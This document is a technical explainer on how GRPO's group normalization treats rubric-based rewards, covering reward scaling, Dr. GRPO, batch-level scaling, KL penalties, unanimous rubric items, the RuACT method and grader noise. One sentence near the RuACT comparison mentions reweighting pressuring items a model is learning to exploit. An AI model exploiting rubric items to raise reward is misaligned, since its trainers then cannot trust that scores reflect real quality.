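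## What GRPO's group normalization cancels and what survives it

The earlier choices all change the reward R, but GRPO trains on the advantage A. Group normalization completely cancels the effect of some choices on A. Others still change A, and a few do so only in GRPO variants that don't divide by the group's standard deviation.

### Why scaling and shifting cancel

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward in a group by the same positive number c and then adds the same number b:

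R′ = c × R + b

The group mean changes in the same way, to c × mean + b. The standard deviation (SD) measures distances from the mean, so adding b doesn't affect it, and it becomes c × SD. The new advantage is:

A′ = c × (R − mean) / (c × SD + ε) = (R − mean) / (SD + ε/c)

Apart from the small constant ε, this is the original advantage. If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero before and after the change.

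Dividing by achievable points is the case where c = 1/Z and b = 0. If every response in the group has the same Z, then S/Z and S give the same advantages. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a method that removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. Z changes from step to step, but all responses in a group share it, so only the choice of remaining items affects the advantages. The paper concludes that there is no normalizer to tune.

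By the same proof, rewording penalties as positive items doesn't change the advantages in standard GRPO, because it multiplies each reward by Z/(Z + P) and adds P/(Z + P). Dividing by the sum of the absolute weights doesn't change them either. Dividing by the sum of the signed weights leaves them unchanged only if that sum is positive. For example, weights of +5, +3 and −10 sum to −2, so a response with 8 points would score −4 and one with −10 points would score +5, and GRPO would train the model toward the worst responses.

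Z can also grow during training. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, a language model compares pairs of responses and adds about eight new items to a prompt's rubric. Because the whole group gets the same new items, the larger Z cancels. The average reward may still fall when new items arrive, even if the responses haven't become worse.

### Dr. GRPO and batch-level scaling

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It removes two divisions from GRPO. One is the division by each response's length, which weakens the penalty per token on long wrong answers. The other is the division by the group's standard deviation, which leaves:

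A = R − group mean

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that Dr. GRPO's advantage is (G − 1)/G times the advantage in RLOO, an older method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The points below about Z and Dr. GRPO therefore also apply to RLOO.

Batch-level scaling also subtracts the group mean, but divides by one standard deviation computed over all prompts in the batch. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of training methods for reasoning models, describes this combination. *Magistral* (2025) instead normalizes over each minibatch, the part of a batch used for one update.

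Suppose a batch has two prompts with four responses each. The responses to one earn 4, 6, 6 and 8 of 10 points, and the responses to the other earn 40, 60, 60 and 80 of 100. Dividing by Z gives both groups rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The table leaves out ε.

| Method | Rewards | Advantages, 10-point prompt | Advantages, 100-point prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Raw | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
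| GRPO | Normalized | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| Dr. GRPO | Raw | −2, 0, 0, +2 | −20, 0, 0, +20 |
| Dr. GRPO | Normalized | −0.2, 0, 0, +0.2 | −0.2, 0, 0, +0.2 |
| Batch-level scaling | Raw | −0.20, 0, 0, +0.20 | −1.99, 0, 0, +1.99 |
| Batch-level scaling | Normalized | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

For the raw totals, the batch standard deviation is the square root of (4 + 4 + 400 + 400)/8, or 10.05. Some programs compute it from the rewards before subtracting the group means, which gives 28.8 because it includes the gap between the two prompts' averages. The larger value shrinks every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so the 100-point prompt still has ten times the weight of the other.

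Under Dr. GRPO with raw points, the 100-point prompt also weighs ten times as much in the update. Dividing by Z gives the two prompts equal weight. Batch-level scaling can't do this, because it divides both prompts by the same number. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, proves that scaling by a constant shared by the whole batch leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee doesn't extend to factors that vary between prompts.

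*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) interprets GRPO's division by the standard deviation as a separate step size for each prompt. Without that division, Z partly sets the step size. If a team divides the rewards for all prompts by the average Z, which is 55 here, GRPO's advantages stay the same. Dr. GRPO's become ±0.036 and ±0.36, so the longer rubric still counts ten times as much.

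The wording of penalties matters under Dr. GRPO for the same reason. Wording them positively multiplies all the advantages on the fever prompt by 10/14. On a prompt with 10 achievable points and 30 points of penalties, it multiplies them by 10/40. The second prompt loses weight relative to the first, even though its responses and their ranking are the same.

Scaling every prompt's rewards by the same factor matters less than scaling some prompts' rewards more than others. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) multiplies mean-centered rewards by 6, which would turn the ±0.2 in the table into ±1.2. A team could often get a similar effect by changing the learning rate. With AdamW, a common optimizer, even that change may be unnecessary, because AdamW divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, which largely cancels a constant factor on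 the whole gradient. AdamW can't correct a difference in scale between two prompts, because it acts after their gradients are added together.

### What survives in standard GRPO

The proof assumes that the same scale and shift apply to every reward in the group, that nothing else is added to the reward, and that no other step depends on the reward's size. Each case below breaks one of these assumptions, starting from the group that earns 4, 6, 6 and 8 of 10 points, with advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41.

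#### Denominators that differ between responses

Suppose a 2-point conditional item doesn't apply to one of the two responses with 6 points, so the program drops it from that response's achievable points. The rewards are now 4/10, 6/8, 6/10 and 8/10, and the advantages are −1.53, +0.72, −0.24 and +1.04. The two responses with 6 points used to have the same advantage, but training now makes the one that avoided the item more probable and the other less probable. GRPO's group normalization therefore doesn't remove the incentive to avoid conditional items.

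A missing verdict can have the same effect. *RuACT* compares its method with a baseline called Reweight, which gives more weight to items on which the responses in a group disagree. All responses get the same new weights, but if a response has no verdict on an item, the program leaves that item out of both the numerator and the denominator of that response's score.

Yang and colleagues avoid the problem in *Rubric Dropout* by removing the same items for every response in a group. Their program derives the random choice from the prompt's identifier and the training step, so even separate workers would pick the same items. Choosing items separately for each response could give identical responses different rewards. On the fever rubric, if two responses both meet items 1 and 2 but not item 3, the one scored without item 3 gets 8/8 and the one scored without item 1 gets 3/5.

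#### Other terms in the reward

Many training programs add something to the rubric reward before GRPO normalizes the total. Suppose the response with 8 points is too long and loses 0.3. How much this matters depends on the scale of the rubric reward:

| Rubric reward | Rewards after the length penalty | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | −1.51, +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 |
| Raw, 10 achievable points | 4, 6, 6, 7.7 | −1.47, +0.06, +0.06, +1.35 |
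| Raw, 100 achievable points | 40, 60, 60, 79.7 | −1.42, +0.01, +0.01, +1.41 |

The penalty makes the best response less probable when rewards are normalized, but has almost no effect when they are raw points. Z therefore determines how many rubric points the length penalty offsets. After normalization, a penalty of 0.3 is equivalent to losing 3 points on the 10-point prompt and 30 points on the 100-point prompt. A designer who wants to deduct the same number of points for excess length on every prompt should subtract the penalty from S before dividing by Z.

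*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes this mismatch for a medical model trained on both rubric verdicts of 0 or 1 and the continuous scores of a separate reward model. Its solution is to sample many responses from the starting model before training and use them to put the rewards on a common scale, which stays fixed. Recomputing the scale during training would let the relative weight of the two rewards drift as the model changes. Another option is GDPO, mentioned by Yang and colleagues, which normalizes each part of the reward separately within the group, so a shared Z cancels again.

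The KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves from its starting point, can be another such term. Most GRPO implementations subtract it outside the advantage. If it is instead included in the reward, GRPO divides it by the group's standard deviation too. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) works out the effect for rewards of 0 or 1. If the model succeeds with probability p, the penalty is multiplied by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and 4.6 when it succeeds 95% of the time, so the penalty is more than twice as strong on the easier prompt.

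#### Filters and thresholds

Whether a filter with a fixed cutoff keeps a group depends on the scale of the rewards. If a program discards groups with a standard deviation below 0.2, it keeps the example group when the rewards are raw points, because their standard deviation is 1.41. Dividing the rewards by 10 lowers the standard deviation to 0.14, so the program discards the group.

A shift can also matter here. Suppose a team saves for later training every response with a reward of at least 0.7. Only the response with 8 points qualifies under the fever rubric's penalty wording, but three responses qualify under the positive wording, where the rewards are 0.57, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.86.

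Some filters don't depend on Z. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose standard deviation is exactly zero, and zero stays zero when divided by Z. Clipping negative totals at zero does change the advantages, because it makes different totals equal.

#### The small constant

In the proof, ε became ε/c, so dividing rewards by Z has the same effect as keeping raw points and multiplying ε by Z. With ε = 0.0001, this lowers the advantage of the best response in the example group from 1.4142 to 1.4132, which is too little to matter.

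The effect is larger when the rewards are nearly equal. Suppose three responses earn 60 of 100 points and a fourth earns 61. On raw points, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73. Dividing the points by 100 lowers the standard deviation to 0.0043 and the advantage to 1.69. If ε were 0.01, the advantage would be 0.52. When ε is much larger than the standard deviation, GRPO behaves like Dr. GRPO with its advantages divided by ε.

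### The reward against the KL penalty

When the KL penalty stands outside the advantage, training balances two aims:

average reward − β × KL

Here KL is the distance from the starting model, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues leave the penalty out because a program that checks mathematical answers stays accurate however far the model moves. They note that a learned reward model, by contrast, may only be reliable for responses like those it was trained on. A language model grading a rubric is closer to a learned reward model than to a checking program. Rezaei and colleagues keep the penalty in their objective, and *RuACT* sets β to 0.001.

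In standard GRPO, dividing a group's rewards by a shared Z doesn't change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, because the advantages stay the same. It does change the balance if GRPO only subtracts the group mean and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that this variant, with the usual form of the KL penalty, gives an objective similar to that of reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a given prompt, maximizing S/Z − β × KL is the same as maximizing S − (β × Z) × KL, so normalizing makes the penalty 10 times as strong relative to raw points on the 10-point prompt and 100 times as strong on the 100-point prompt.

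It is a standard result that a model at the exact optimum of this objective would have multiplied the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(R/β). Suppose two responses earn 4 and 8 of 10 points, both are equally probable at the start, and β is 0.2. The normalized rewards differ by 0.4, so the better response would become e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the other. With raw points, the difference is 4 and the ratio would be e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the KL penalty would hardly restrain the model.

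A team that switches from raw to normalized rewards under Dr. GRPO should therefore retune β, though no single value will reproduce the old balance if Z varies between prompts.

### Items with the same verdict for every response

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that with a weighted-sum reward, GRPO's advantages depend on the weighted differences between responses' verdicts. An item on which all responses get the same verdict therefore doesn't affect the advantages.

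*RuACT* derives this from the standard formula. If every response passes an item with weight w, the item adds w/Z to every reward, and subtracting the mean removes it. If every response fails the item, it adds nothing. In both cases w is still part of Z, but this scales the deviations and the standard deviation equally, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the scaling remains.

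Suppose the example rubric gets another item worth 10 points:

| New 10-point item | Z | Rewards | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −0.2, 0, 0, +0.2 |
| All responses fail it | 20 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 |
| All responses pass it | 20 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 |

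The new item halves Dr. GRPO's advantages even though it doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones. With batch-level scaling, it halves the prompt's weight relative to the other prompts. Penalties aren't part of Z, so without a zero floor, a penalty that every response incurs lowers every reward by the same amount and has no effect under any of the three methods.

Such items are common. *RuACT* recorded the verdicts while GRPO trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the medical prompts published by Gunjal and colleagues. All eight responses to a prompt got the same verdict in 60.88% of 122,768 prompt–item pairs (all failed in 25.19% and all passed in 35.69%). Almost every group (99.06%) had at least one such item, and 75.06% had at least one of each kind.

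If these items also carried 60.88% of the achievable points, Dr. GRPO's advantages would be 39% as large as with a Z that left them out. The true figure may differ because the count ignores weights and treats a penalty every response avoided as a pass. The share also varies between prompts, so Dr. GRPO would give less weight to a prompt where most items are already met or still too hard to meet.

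Removing these items from Z isn't clearly an improvement. If the responses differed only on a 1-point item, Z would shrink to 1, and the rewards for passing and failing that item would differ by 1, as much as the rewards for a perfect response and an empty one on another prompt. Z would also depend on which responses the model happened to sample.

Some of the agreement among responses is due to chance. Bay and Yearick calculate how often all G responses to a prompt get the same right-or-wrong mark, and their formula also works for a single item. If each response passes with probability p, independently of the others, all verdicts agree with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.95, that is 66% with eight responses and 44% with sixteen. The model may still be able to pass an item that every response in the group failed. But in a test with the untrained Qwen3-4B, *RuACT* found that even 64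 new samples per prompt produced a passing response for only 21% of the items that all eight original responses had failed.

Items that every response in a group passes can also become more common as the model improves. During *RuACT*'s training run, the share of groups with at least one such item rose from 88.75% to 91.48%. Chen and colleagues, who train one model to write both answers and rubrics, describe the same process for whole rubrics, where a fixed rubric stops separating the answers once the model has learned to meet it.

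The cancellation also happens without a single weighted total. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that interpret images, normalizes each item separately within the group, and an item with unanimous verdicts still contributes nothing. But the cancellation does depend on adding up the items. Yazdani and colleagues instead use a statistical model in which an item that every response passes can shift some estimates more than others, and thereby change the gaps between rewards and the resulting advantages.

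### RuACT's remedy

Reweighting an item can't help if all responses get the same verdict on it, because its contribution is the same for every response, whatever the weight. *RuACT* therefore treats the two kinds of constant item differently.

When all responses fail an item, the model needs an example of the missing behavior. On 100 such prompt–item pairs, stating the item in the prompt raised the pass rate from 1.13% to 91.25%, while generic instructions raised it only to 3.38%. During training, the program adds the failed items with the largest weights, up to three, to the prompt, and a frozen copy of the model writes one response to it. If that response earns a higher reward than every ordinary response, the program trains the model to match the copy's next-token predictions on the best ordinary response. The copy makes these predictions with the added items in its prompt. This training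 uses a separate loss, so group normalization can't cancel it.

Responses that all pass an item may still differ in how well they meet it. A separate grader found differences in quality for 71% of such items, compared with 29% of the items that all responses failed. *RuACT* has another language model propose narrower items and keeps up to three that some responses pass and others fail. The original item keeps half its weight, and the new ones share the other half.

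For example, suppose all four responses pass item 1 of the fever rubric, which is worth 5 points, and two of them also explain why the answer is correct. If we split the item into 2.5 points for the answer and 2.5 for the explanation, those two responses still earn 5 points, while the others earn 2.5. Z remains 10, so the split creates a gap of 0.25 in normalized reward without giving the topic more weight.

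*RuACT* trained two sizes of Qwen3 for 200 steps with each method. The averages cover four medical and scientific benchmarks, scored from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, average | Qwen3-4B, average | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.04 | 56.52 | 37.62 |
| Reweight | 45.27 | 57.28 | 38.46 |
| RuACT, failed items only | 46.29 | 57.59 | 38.57 |
| RuACT, passed items only | 46.98 | 57.34 | 38.77 |
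| RuACT, both | 47.17 | 59.12 | 40.12 |

The full method beats GRPO by 2.1 and 2.6 points on average, and the gains were similar with a different grader. All methods used the same random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be noise. *RuACT* needs more computation per step to write guided responses and new items.

A simpler method, GRPO with DAPO's sampling, came close to *RuACT* on the two medical benchmarks. DAPO's sampling replaces groups whose rewards are all equal. With Qwen3-4B, this method averaged 47.78, compared with 48.23 for *RuACT* and 45.59 for GRPO alone. The two approaches address different problems, and a team could combine them. A group can have varied rewards and still contain many constant items, which DAPO's sampling would leave in place.

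More variation in rewards isn't enough by itself. When *RuACT* applied its new items to fresh responses, the ranking by reward agreed with an independent judgment of quality in 60.77% of comparisons, up from 57.74% with the original items. Shuffling the new items so that they no longer matched gave even more pairs of responses different rewards, but agreement fell to 53.62%.

The evidence on reweighting is mixed. The Reweight baseline did slightly better than GRPO in *RuACT*'s runs. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, the method that inspired Reweight, by training Qwen3-8B on medical prompts. Over steps 400 to 600, the POW3R model averaged 27.0% on difficult HealthBench prompts under a strong grader, compared with 28.2% for ordinary GRPO. Their best scores during training were nearly equal, at 31.0% and 31.2%, so POW3R fell behind late in the run. *RuACT*'s runs ended at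 step 200 and may have been too short to show this. Yang and colleagues suggest that reweighting puts the most pressure on the items that the model is learning to exploit.

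## What dividing by the group's standard deviation distorts

Suppose four responses to a 100-point prompt earn 58, 60, 60 and 62 points, while four responses to another 100-point prompt earn 40, 60, 60 and 80. The gaps in the second group are ten times as large, but GRPO gives both groups the same advantages.

| Points earned | Standard deviation of normalized rewards | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
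|---|---|---|---|
| 58, 60, 60, 62 | 0.014 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −0.02, 0, 0, +0.02 |
| 40, 60, 60, 80 | 0.141 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −0.2, 0, 0, +0.2 |

GRPO enlarges the differences in the first group tenfold relative to those in the second. A gap of 2 points, which may come from one minor item, affects training as much as a gap of 20. Dividing by achievable points can't prevent this, because a Z shared by the whole group cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

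Enlarging small gaps can help late in training, when most responses are already good and the remaining improvements may be worth only a few points each. Without the division, those improvements would have little effect compared with larger gaps on other prompts. But if a small gap comes from a grader's mistake, the model learns from the mistake as strongly as it would from a real improvement. A small standard deviation doesn't show which is happening, and it may just mean that the rubric is long.

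### Rubric length

Suppose a rubric has n items of equal weight, and each response meets each item with probability p, independently of the others. The number of items met has variance n × p × (1 − p). The normalized reward is that number divided by n, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n and its standard deviation is:

SD = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.25 for a rubric with 4 items and 0.10 for one with 25, because strengths and weaknesses on different items average out more in the longer rubric.

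The table shows how much each rubric counts in training. The typical advantage is the root-mean-square advantage in a large group. The last column divides the 4-item figure by the 25-item figure.

| | 4 items | 25 items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical advantage, GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical advantage, Dr. GRPO, normalized rewards | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Typical advantage, Dr. GRPO, raw points | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
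| Gain from meeting one more item, GRPO | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Gain from meeting one more item, Dr. GRPO, normalized rewards | 0.25 | 0.04 | 6.25 |
| Gain from meeting one more item, Dr. GRPO, raw points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO gives the two prompts equal weight. Dr. GRPO with normalized rewards gives the short rubric 2.5 times the weight of the long one, and with raw points it does the opposite. Batch-level scaling gives the same ratios as Dr. GRPO. In the earlier example, Dr. GRPO with normalized rewards gave the 10-point and 100-point prompts equal weight only because their groups had the same normalized spread.

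A team that wants every prompt to count equally therefore has a reason to keep GRPO's division when its rubrics vary in length. *PRBench* limits rubrics to between 10 and 30 items. If the items were independent, Dr. GRPO would give a 10-item rubric about 1.7 times the weight of a 30-item one.

### Correlated and unequal items

Real items are rarely independent. A careful response tends to meet many items at once, and an evasive one tends to miss many. If every pair of items has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

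SD = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Correlation | SD, 4 items | SD, 25 items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Even a weak positive correlation between items removes much of the effect of rubric length, because a long rubric has many pairs of items. At a correlation of 0.2, Dr. GRPO with normalized rewards weights the two prompts almost equally. Items can also be negatively correlated, as when one rewards completeness and another rewards brevity. An average correlation of −0.03 would lower the standard deviation of the 25-item rubric from 0.10 to about 0.05, and GRPO would enlarge its reward differences about twice as much.

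Unequal weights make a rubric's rewards vary as much as those of a shorter rubric with equal weights. If the items are independent, n in the first formula becomes the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the fever rubric's three positive items, this is 10²/(25 + 9 + 4) = 2.6. For a rubric with one 10-point item and twenty 1-point items, it is 7.5.

Items with unanimous verdicts have the opposite effect, because they stay in the denominator. If 15 of the 25 items have unanimous verdicts and responses meet each of the other 10 half the time, the standard deviation is 0.06 instead of 0.10.

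### Difficulty weighting for pass/fail rewards

A pass/fail reward is a rubric with a single item. Its standard deviation is sqrt(p(1 − p)), where p is now the chance that a response succeeds. GRPO's division therefore multiplies the update from each prompt by 1/sqrt(p(1 − p)), and the same factor applies to a KL penalty included in the reward. This factor is larger for very easy and very hard prompts than for medium ones. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, and it is one reason they removed the division in Dr. GRPO.

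A hard prompt can have a larger factor than a medium one without having more influence. Bay and Yearick show that a GRPO update on a pass/fail prompt is the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient for the right responses and the average gradient for the wrong ones. Under Dr. GRPO, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared.

| Success rate | Factor from dividing | Multiplier, GRPO | Multiplier, Dr. GRPO |
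|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

If the two average gradients differ by the same amount on every prompt, a prompt at 50% counts 2.3 times as much as one at 5% under GRPO, and 5.3 times as much under Dr. GRPO. Medium prompts therefore still count more when the standard deviation is divided out, but by a smaller factor.

Whether to call this a bias depends on the goal. Training without the division raises the average success rate, while training with it, in large groups, raises the average of 2 × arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate on a prompt. By that measure, going from 5% to 10% or from 90% to 95% counts 1.9 times as much as going from 50% to 55%. A team that cares only about average success has no reason to want this, but a team that doesn't want training to neglect its hardest prompts might.

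Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. Dividing by the standard deviation increased the share of the training signal that came from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their experiment with 6,000 simulated prompts, GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO made little progress on them.

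Small groups weaken the weighting because they often contain no right answer to a hard prompt. Bay and Yearick calculate that in a group of eight, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets only 54% of the update it would get in a very large group. Reaching 95% of the large-group update would take 69 responses, compared with 11 for a prompt with a 50% success rate. The factor also has a limit. In a group of eight with one right answer, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the factor is 3.0. Ge and colleagues point out that this is only 1.5 times the factor for an even split.

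### What carries over to graded rewards

That limit doesn't apply to graded rewards. A pass/fail group of eight with mixed results always has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, but the standard deviation of rubric rewards can be much closer to zero. For the two groups at the start of this section, the factors are 71 and 7.1. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore shift weight between prompts far more with rubric rewards than with pass/fail rewards.

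The link between difficulty and standard deviation in pass/fail rewards holds only partly for rubric rewards. If 25 equal, independent items each have a 5% chance of being met, the standard deviation is 0.044, compared with 0.10 when each has a 50% chance. That ratio of 2.3 is the same as for pass/fail rewards. But suppose every response meets 12 of the items and misses another 12, and responses meet the last one half the time. The average reward is 0.5, so the prompt looks moderately difficult, but the standard deviation is only 0.02. GRPO therefore multiplies differences in reward by 50, which gives this one item as much influence as all the differences on a prompt where responses vary widely.

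With pass/fail rewards, a group's average reward m determines its standard deviation, which is sqrt(m(1 − m)). With rewards that can take any value from 0 to 1, this is only the upper limit, and a group reaches it only if every reward is 0 or 1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges reward differences in a graded group at least as much as in a pass/fail group with the same average. To see which prompts GRPO affects most in this way, a team has to look at standard deviations as well as average rewards.

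### Grader noise

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. If the noise is independent of quality, the variance of the rewards is the sum of the variances of quality and noise. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much a noisy group counts relative to other groups, but it doesn't make any one group noisier, because it scales quality and noise equally. In this example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 on every prompt.

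| SD of true quality | SD of rewards | Share of variance from noise | Typical advantage, GRPO | Typical advantage, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141 | 0.143 | 2% | 1 | 0.143 |
| 0.014 | 0.024 | 67% | 1 | 0.024 |
| 0 | 0.020 | 100% | 1 | 0.020 |

In the last row, all the responses are equally good and only the grader's errors separate them. GRPO gives this group as much weight as the first, while Dr. GRPO gives it about a seventh as much. Li and colleagues conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together.

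In *RAGEN-2*, a study of training agents that act over several turns, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) prove that the error in GRPO's estimate of a prompt's gradient has a lower bound proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance. This ratio is the noise share in the table above, and it can't exceed 1 because their definition of reward variance includes the noise. The noise in the advantages is therefore bounded, although they describe it as growing when the reward variance shrinks. The harm comes from the useful part of the advantages shrinking toward zero while the group keeps its full weight.

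The amount of noise also depends on the rubric's length. Suppose the grader gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, independently, and responses truly meet each item half the time. With n items, real differences between responses then contribute 0.16/n to the variance of the normalized reward, and grader errors contribute 0.09/n. Errors make up 36% of the variance whether the rubric has 4 items or 25, so the longer rubric's smaller spread doesn't mean its rewards are less reliable.

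Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't reliably reduce the weight of noise when rubrics vary in length. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good, errors alone produce a standard deviation of 0.15 with 4 items and 0.06 with 25. Dr. GRPO would give that 4-item group more weight than a 25-item group with real differences and a standard deviation of 0.10.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested the effect of grader errors by training a 1B-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and randomly reversing some of the grader's pass/fail verdicts. With 10% reversed, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from accurate verdicts. With 30% reversed, the figures were 61% and 83%, measured on a different set of questions. Rewarding only the format of the answer preserved 30% and 16%.

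Hou argues that random reversals do so little harm because they only scale and shift the expected reward, which GRPO would cancel. At a 10% error rate, for example, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. GRPO does cancel the shift, but it doesn't fully cancel the scaling, because it divides by the standard deviation of the noisy verdicts. For a prompt at 50% success, that standard deviation stays at 0.5 while the average reward gap between right and wrong answers falls from 1 to 0.8, so the gap in advantages falls from 2 to 1.6. At 5% success, the gap in advantages falls by half, from 4.6 to 2.3, because the grader wrongly passes 9.5% of all responses and correctly passes only 4.5%. Grader errors therefore do more damage on hard prompts, which GRPO's division was supposed to help.

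Grader errors can also reduce the effective weight of a single rubric item. If the grader reverses 30% of its verdicts on a 3-point item, meeting the item raises the expected total by only 3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.2 points. Group normalization can't restore the lost weight, because it adjusts only the total score. It also doesn't remove errors that favor certain responses, such as extra credit for long ones.

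### The argument for keeping the division

Ge and colleagues defend the division with an argument about curvature, which measures how quickly a gradient changes as the model changes. Where curvature is low, the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, so training can safely take a longer step. For pass/fail rewards, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate, near the current model, is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation. A prompt with a low standard deviation therefore has low curvature, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it the longer step that low curvature allows.

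They also prove a better guarantee on training speed with the division than without it, as long as the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. The proof assumes that each question has one right answer, that the model has a simplified form and that updates on different prompts don't interfere. In their experiments, interference was slight at first and grew during training. An estimate of curvature had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance when they measured both at the same point in training, and no correlation when they measured them at different points.

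Part of the argument carries over to rubrics. If one prompt's rewards are a tenth as far apart as another's but otherwise identical, both its gradient and its curvature are a tenth as large, and a step ten times as long is safe. But the proof also assumes exact gradients and exactly known variances, so it doesn't address the main objection to the division, which is that a longer step isn't useful when the reward differences come from grader noise.

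### Experiments with and without the division

None of the following experiments used rubric rewards. The experiment by Li and colleagues is the closest, because its rewards were graded and noisy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight responses per prompt and scores from a learned reward model. They ran GRPO with and without dividing by the standard deviation for each of three rewards. One was the reward model's score alone, and the other two multiplied that score by different measures of how much a response differs from others in its group.

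| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × difference in wording | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Each cell gives the result with the division, then the result without it. Removing the division improved eight of the nine results, and the one decline is well within the benchmark's margin of error. GPT-4o judged the first two benchmarks, so these gains don't depend on the reward model used in training. But each result comes from a single training run. Removing the division also changes the strength of the objective's KL penalty relative to the reward, which may explain some of the difference. On mathematics problems with exact pass/fail rewards, the division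 made little difference, as expected from the noise argument.

Ge and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics with a smaller model. They compared GRPO's division with batch-level scaling and with no division, keeping everything else the same. Each figure is the average accuracy, in percent, over three runs.

| Method | 1.5B model, GSM8K easy | 1.5B model, GSM8K hard | 1.5B model, MATH level 2 | 7B model, MATH levels 1–5 |
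|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 | 85.4 |
| No division | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 | 86.1 |

On the 1.5B model, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation scored highest on all three tests and batch-level scaling came second, even though every method used the learning rate that worked best without division. The methods performed alike for the first 100 steps, then separated as success rates on different prompts spread out. On the 7B model, the three averages are too close to rank. That model could solve 68% of its training problems at the start, which left few prompts that still gave a signal, and those were similarly difficult.

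In a separate run on harder problems, the 7B model scored about 2 percentage points higher on a held-out competition test with GRPO's division than with batch-level scaling, and about 6 points higher than with no division. Ge and colleagues ran each method only once in this setting, but the results fit their prediction that the division helps when many prompts remain unsolved and the spread of rewards differs between prompts. These spreads can differ much more with rubric rewards, so the division would have a larger effect, though not necessarily a better one.

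Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation made little difference in Hou's GSM8K experiments. Four variants of GRPO, each trained for 80 steps with two random seeds, had average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, did best, with 52.9% and 54.4% in its two runs, compared with 52.6% for one run of standard GRPO. These differences are about as large as those between two runs of the same variant. Dr. GRPO also changes how training accounts for response length, so its results don't isolate the effect of the division.

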